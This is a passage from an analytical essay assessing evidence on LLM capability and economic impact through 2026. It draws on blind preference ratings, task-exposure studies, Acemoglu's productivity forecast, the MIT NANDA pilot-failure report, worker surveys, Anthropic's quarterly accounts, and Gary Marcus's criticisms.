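Users' preferences can differ widely from test scores. After GPT-5's release, thousands of people petitioned for the return of GPT-4o, which scored about 21 points lower on Epoch AI's index. They may have liked its manner better, or used it for conversations in which it was already good enough, such as getting help with a birthday message, where they wouldn't notice that a newer model is better at number theory.

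A few thousand signatures are weak evidence about the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. Users who were happy with the change had no reason to sign. Users also knew which model was which, and Altman had raised their expectations.

Blind comparisons avoid these problems. A person types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. On the scale that such sites commonly use, the chance that people prefer the model with the higher rating is

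p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference between the ratings. A lead of 50 points means that people prefer the better model 57% of the time. A site with many thousands of votes can detect that difference easily, but a person who asks a few questions a day probably can't. A series of such leads would still add up. After four of them, people would prefer the newest model to the oldest 76% of the time. So users might be right that no single release felt like much and still be using a far better model than they had two years earlier.

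Votes of this kind measure which reply people prefer, and that isn't always the correct one. A voter who doesn't know the answer may choose the longer or friendlier reply.

Readers of Newport's blog reported different experiences. One with a PhD in a very specialized field tried GPT-5's reasoning mode on a problem from work and got confident nonsense with invented references. Another said reasoning models had made them much more productive at work. The specialist also said their employer allowed only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for work. If many employers were that slow to adopt new models, companies in August 2025 could hardly have told Marcus whether the newest ones were more useful.

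### Whether the work gets better

In 2025, AI agents improved very unevenly across the tasks people could delegate to them. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport accepts that coding agents had become impressively good at multi-step programming problems, but argues that nothing comparable appeared for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose an item from a menu on a real estate website. Marcus told him that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools", and that LLM-based agents would never deliver what the companies had promised.

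By late 2026 there was much stronger evidence that models were doing better work, at least in software and AI research. Between March and October, OpenAI's agents doubled the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that they completed without help, and models' time horizons grew from hours to about a working week. Models also improved on benchmarks during this period. A year earlier, Marcus had said that benchmark gains were not accompanied by such improvements in work.

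It is less clear how much this has changed the output of people who use the models. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up the whole field much.

METR had far better access to the facts for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic showed METR internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research, but removed most of what METR had found most informative from the published version, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the best available evidence on the question. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Most of it would in any case be about AI research, not the financial returns of the ordinary companies that Marcus had in mind.

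### Kaplan on better algorithms

Marcus wrote after GPT-5 came out that nobody with intellectual integrity should still believe that "pure scaling" would lead to AGI. Scaling means making the same kind of model bigger and training it on more data with more computing power. If progress had depended on scaling alone, it would have had to slow once companies could no longer afford to scale further.

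Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, which is roughly what 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do in three months. Outside estimates of the models' training totals had typically been higher.

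The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there notes that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Claude Fable, to have used more. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, made the same general point as Kaplan. He explained that more efficient training can make a model more capable with the same computing power or less, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026).

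Computing power still matters a great deal, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to test many ideas for better algorithms and find the few that work. Some ideas also produce large gains only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If a company adopted the design and built the larger model, there would be no single correct way to work out how much of the improvement came from the algorithm and how much from the chips.

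Kaplan's account supports Marcus on one point, since it implies that making models bigger was not enough. But Marcus expected progress to come from neurosymbolic AI with explicit models of the world. The algorithms Kaplan describes are mostly better ways to train neural networks, including reinforcement learning, which Marcus treated as little more than a way to raise scores.

### The remark then and now

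Marcus was reporting what he had heard, and in August 2025 that was a fair impression. GPT-5 was only slightly better than the models just before it, pretraining at OpenAI had barely improved for years, and agents outside programming mostly didn't work. Still, he offered no survey, and few companies could have had time to compare the latest models properly. He also conceded that scores had gone up. Wilkins quoted the whole remark, including that concession, in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI*, but added that progress on benchmarks seemed to be slowing too. Epoch AI's index contradicts that claim.

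Marcus has since changed his tone about one product, Claude Code, which Anthropic first released in February 2025. In April 2026 he called it the biggest advance in AI since the LLM. So by his own account, one of the most useful products of the decade came from the year whose models had seemed to make so little difference. He was praising the program around the model, but how well such an agent works also depends heavily on the model.

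The remark no longer holds for programming, mathematics and AI research. A software company can give models from late 2026 much longer tasks than it could give models from 2025. The remark may still be right about work that a program can't check, such as advising a client or running a meeting. Higher scores on mathematics and coding tests don't show whether it is, and neither do the impressions of people who use a chatbot for things it already did well.

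## What does the economic evidence show?

Programs can't check most paid work, so the results employers get from AI are useful evidence of how well it does such work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think employers get too little from these systems for them to be generally intelligent. They write that even the best systems can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, that AI will barely raise economy-wide productivity, and that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. They cite four sources from 2023 to 2025, none of which supports its point as well as they suggest.

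### Which jobs are exposed to language models?

For the claim about tasks, the three cite two papers that first appeared in March 2023. One of them, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), calls a task "exposed" if an LLM could at least halve the time a person needs for it without making the result worse. The researchers and a group of annotators who had reviewed OpenAI's models rated work activities from O\*NET, a US government database whose 19,265 tasks range from emailing order confirmations to setting up a ventilator. GPT-4 rated the tasks separately.

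| Share of tasks exposed | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| With an LLM alone | 15% | 14% |
| With an LLM and extra software that someone could build around it | 47% | 56% |

The 15% may be what Quattrociocchi and colleagues mean by a small fraction, but it measures the share of tasks that LLMs could help people do in half the time or less, not the share that LLMs do reliably. Drafting would count as exposed if an LLM halved a lawyer's drafting time, even if the lawyer still had to correct every page, but not if it saved 40% of the time and never made a mistake. Nobody in the study tested an LLM on the tasks and checked the results.

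The ratings are also rough. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators came from a narrow range of occupations and often had to judge unfamiliar work. On exposure to an LLM alone, the human and GPT-4 ratings agreed 80.8% of the time, while two sets of random labels with the same totals would have agreed about 75% of the time.

The human raters were thinking of the text-only chatbots of early 2023, which were no longer "state-of-the-art" when the rebuttal appeared. By then people were using agents such as Claude Code, so the second row of the table is closer to their situation. Its estimate of about half of all tasks is not a small fraction, though it was a guess about software that mostly didn't exist yet.

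The other paper can't support the claim at all. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, gave more than 800 occupations a score:

score = Σ (A × L × I) / Σ (L × I), summed over 52 human abilities

- A is how closely language modeling is related to an ability, such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness, according to a crowdsourced survey.
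- L is how prevalent that ability is in the occupation.
- I is how important it is there.

The score is a weighted average. If a job needed only two abilities, both equally, and their relatedness to language modeling was 0.9 and 0.1, the job would score 0.5. Telemarketers scored highest, followed by university teachers of English, foreign languages and history. The formula doesn't measure how well a model performs, so the ranking would have been the same if language models had been much better or much worse.

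The claim may well have been true anyway. OpenAI's record of how many delegated tasks its agents finish is much better evidence, because the agents actually attempted the work.

### Where the 0.66% comes from

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, forecast how much AI would add to *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which makes the calculation very short:

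gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If tasks that make up 10% of the economy become 20% cheaper, for instance, productivity rises by 2%. Acemoglu based his own figures for the share of the economy affected and the cost savings on earlier estimates.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | about 20% | Eloundou and colleagues' ratings |
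| Exposed tasks that are worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| **Share of tasks affected** | **4.6%** | 20% × 23% |
| Saving in labor costs on those tasks | 27% | Experiments with early AI tools for writing and customer support |
| **Average saving in all costs** | **14.4%** | Labor is a little over half of costs |

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. The 4.6% figure depends on the same ratings that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite for their claim about tasks, so the two pieces of evidence are not independent.

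The 23% and 27% figures may be too low for newer systems. The 23% came from computer vision, where a company might have to build a custom system to inspect, say, the loaves in one bakery. An LLM that already does many jobs is much cheaper to adapt to a new one. The 27% came from tools that helped a person who still did most of the work, whereas agents can now finish some tasks that would take a person hours. If half of the exposed tasks were worth automating and AI cut their labor costs by 50%, the same formula would give about 2.7%, four times the original forecast, with the same share of tasks exposed.

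*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the forecast leaves out the most important channels, above all AI's effect on research. If AI helps scientists find better batteries or drugs, productivity rises in ways that savings on today's tasks don't measure. This objection has become stronger since AI began to solve major open problems in mathematics, although a mathematical proof doesn't by itself make anything cheaper.

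Acemoglu may be right about the size of the effect, but his 0.66% is a forecast for a decade that has barely begun, so it isn't evidence that AI has already failed to produce economic gains. His formula also has no term for intelligence, so even a machine as capable as any human would add almost nothing if it cost more to run than the people it could replace.

### The report behind "95% of AI pilots fail"

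In August 2025 news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, and technology shares fell. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), which drew on interviews with people from 52 organizations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and a review of more than 300 AI projects that companies had announced. The rebuttal lists the report's author as "Nanda, M.", but NANDA is an MIT Media Lab project that develops technology for connecting AI agents to one another.

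| Share of organizations that had | General chatbots | Tools for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Run a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |

The 95% is everyone outside the 5% in the last column. That includes the 80% of organizations that had never piloted a task-specific tool and so could not have had a pilot fail. Among those that had run a pilot, one in four succeeded. The podcast host Rob Wiblin pointed this out in an episode recorded on 13 February 2026, four days before the longer version of the rebuttal appeared. He added that if the 5% refers to the 52 organizations, it is only two or three companies.

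Wiblin considers one in four an impressive rate. That is a little generous, because two-thirds of the organizations that investigated such tools never piloted them, and some of those had presumably rejected the tools after looking at them. One executive told the researchers that perhaps one or two of the dozens of demonstrations that year were useful.

The definition of success is a bigger problem. In the notes to their chart, Challapally and colleagues count a tool as successful if users or executives "remarked" that it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. Their appendix instead defines success as deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets, and they looked for returns six months after the pilot. Their summary reports the result as "zero return" for 95% of organizations. A tool that broke even after six months and made money in its second year could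 count as a failure. They concede that six months may be too short.

Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the report never presents the data behind the 95% figure. Other critics worried more about motives, because Challapally and colleagues conclude that companies need agents that remember and learn, and name NANDA among the frameworks that will make this possible. Kahn (2025) raised this possible conflict of interest in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* but saw no sign that the researchers had skewed their results. He also noted that the finding was not unusual, since the consulting firm Capgemini had reported in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production.

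Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite only one survey for their claim that "only a minority of firms" report worthwhile returns, and other surveys have had different results. Romero (2025) points out in *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies* that a Wharton business school report published ten weeks after the NANDA headlines found that 75% of enterprises already saw positive returns.

Users' answers to Challapally and colleagues support the rebuttal far better than the figure about returns does, although the answers are from the first half of 2025. Users said that the tools didn't learn from feedback, needed the same background information every time and broke down in unusual cases. For a complex project lasting several weeks, 90% would choose a junior colleague over an AI, while 70% preferred the AI for quick jobs such as emails and summaries. A junior colleague usually remembers a correction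 the next day, which is part of what people mean by flexible intelligence.

The same researchers found that employees at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, but only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription. A company's official projects can therefore fail even when its staff find the technology useful.

### Hours saved in 2026

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how many people benefit, using a much larger survey of 38,375 US adults from the summer of 2026.

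- 55% of workers did not use AI for their work even once a month.
- 33% used it and said it saved them at least an hour a week.
- 9% said it saved them eight hours or more, and this small group accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

Time savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority. These are people's own estimates, and few will have timed themselves with and without AI. If the estimates are roughly right, AI already saves about one worker in eleven the equivalent of a day's work each week, and saves most workers no time.

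Scientists are among the heaviest users of AI. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They spent most of that time on more research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall emphasizes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helped less in the laboratory.

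A backlog like this limits what even an excellent assistant can add. Suppose a project takes four weeks of reading, analysis and writing, and six weeks of experiments. An AI that does the first part twice as fast saves two weeks, and one that does it instantly saves only four. To save more, it would have to design better experiments or run them. Economic data can therefore make a very capable system look only moderately useful.

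Scientists also still supervise the work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. This fits the rebuttal's point that LLMs depend on people to evaluate and correct them. That rate doesn't show how often the answers were wrong, because scientists may ask for clarification of a correct answer or drop a bad one without replying. Most of the researchers behind these two studies work for Google or OpenAI, which sell the products the scientists were using.

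### Anthropic's accounts

Customers' spending is stronger evidence than their survey answers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. The company published the figures in a November filing, shortly before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (Caijing, 2026), a Chinese news report, both cover the filing.

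| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating profit | $2.24 billion | $2.46 billion |
| Adjusted margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted figures leave out share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. The company mainly blamed the operating loss on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rise in value of its convertible notes.

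According to Caijing, more than 11,900 customers each brought in over $100,000 a year, and net revenue retention was about 900%. Retention normally compares existing customers' spending with what the same customers spent a year earlier, so these customers were spending roughly nine times as much, which companies don't usually do after a failed pilot.

The accounts show that thousands of organizations think the models are worth paying for, but not how many of them benefit enough to justify the cost. Some buyers may be experimenting with their investors' money, or spending heavily because they fear falling behind.

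### Marcus's case in November 2026

Marcus was not impressed by the revenue. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) repeated on 13 November a warning he first gave in August 2023, that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. He argues that all the companies use similar techniques and data, so none can keep a lead for long, and that competition then forces prices down while the cost of building and running the models stays high. He cites a report that the Claude 5.5 models alone cost $10 billion to develop.

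Marcus is right about much of this. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Marcus says that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have never been demonstrably profitable, except for one quarter at Anthropic. Anthropic did return to a loss after that quarter by the ordinary accounting measure.

But this part of the argument is about who gets the money. If several companies sell equally good models, competition passes most of the benefit on to customers, however intelligent the models are. Similarly, airlines have often struggled to make a profit even though their planes work.

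Marcus's second argument is that customers' experience bears out his warning that LLMs were unreliable. He points to "a raft of studies showing a lack of ROI" (return on investment) and to the "Klarna effect", in which companies make extravagant claims about AI and later rehire people. This is more relevant to general intelligence, because if employers have to replace an AI system with people after a few months, it probably can't do the job. However, he doesn't name the studies in the post, and the NANDA report is a poor one to rely on.

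Marcus's remaining evidence is the stock market. Over six months, Nvidia's shares had fallen by 29% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, by 54%. He thought Anthropic would be lucky to reach a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its shares began trading six days later and closed the first day at a price that valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Marcus had admitted in the same post that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. Share prices reflect guesses about future profits, so none of these figures is strong evidence of what the models can do.

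### Can a general intelligence fail to pay?

According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues answer that speed, efficiency and profitability are a "potential output" of general intelligence, not part of its definition. They must be right about the definition, because a teacher who retires and earns nothing is as intelligent as before.

Economic impact can still be evidence about whether AGI has arrived without being part of its definition. Similarly, dry streets mean it probably hasn't just rained, even though wet streets aren't part of the definition of rain. One more competent adult has no visible effect on a country's economy, but millions of cheap copies of one should have a very large effect, and companies can already run LLMs in enormous numbers. If LLMs could do almost everything a human mind can do, the lack of a large economic effect would eventually need an explanation.

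The usual explanation for the weak returns from LLMs in 2025 is that new technologies spread slowly. Eloundou and colleagues describe LLMs as a general-purpose technology, like printing or the steam engine, and note that the effects of such technologies take decades to unfold because businesses first have to find new ways of working. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. If LLMs follow the same course, weak returns in 2025 are almost no evidence of how capable the models are.

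This explanation works less well for a general intelligence than for a motor. A new employee learns how the office works, asks about the odd cases and remembers the answers, so the company doesn't have to redesign its whole business around them. If firms have to rebuild their procedures before an AI system is useful, that is some evidence that the system lacks an employee's adaptability. The complaints Challapally and colleagues collected about tools that never learn are evidence of the same kind.

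Some obstacles to adoption have nothing to do with ability, however. A new accountant gets a login, access to the files and legal responsibility for mistakes. A company's lawyers might take months to approve the same access for an equally able AI system, and the system could never be legally responsible for its mistakes. The rate of adoption alone can't show how much is due to ability and how much to these other obstacles.

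The effect on jobs has been small so far. Marcus (2026) wrote in October, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, that the harm to employment had been more modest than some people expected, and that he was glad of it. A small effect would make sense if LLMs mostly help people with parts of their jobs. It also fits Chen and colleagues' Oracle, which responds only when asked.

Higher profits would not have proved the essay right either. Spreadsheets have saved companies a lot of money, and they have no general intelligence. Anthropic's $17 billion is good evidence that its models are useful, and for far more than spreadsheets are, but customers would pay just as much for a system that excelled at programming and could do nothing else well.
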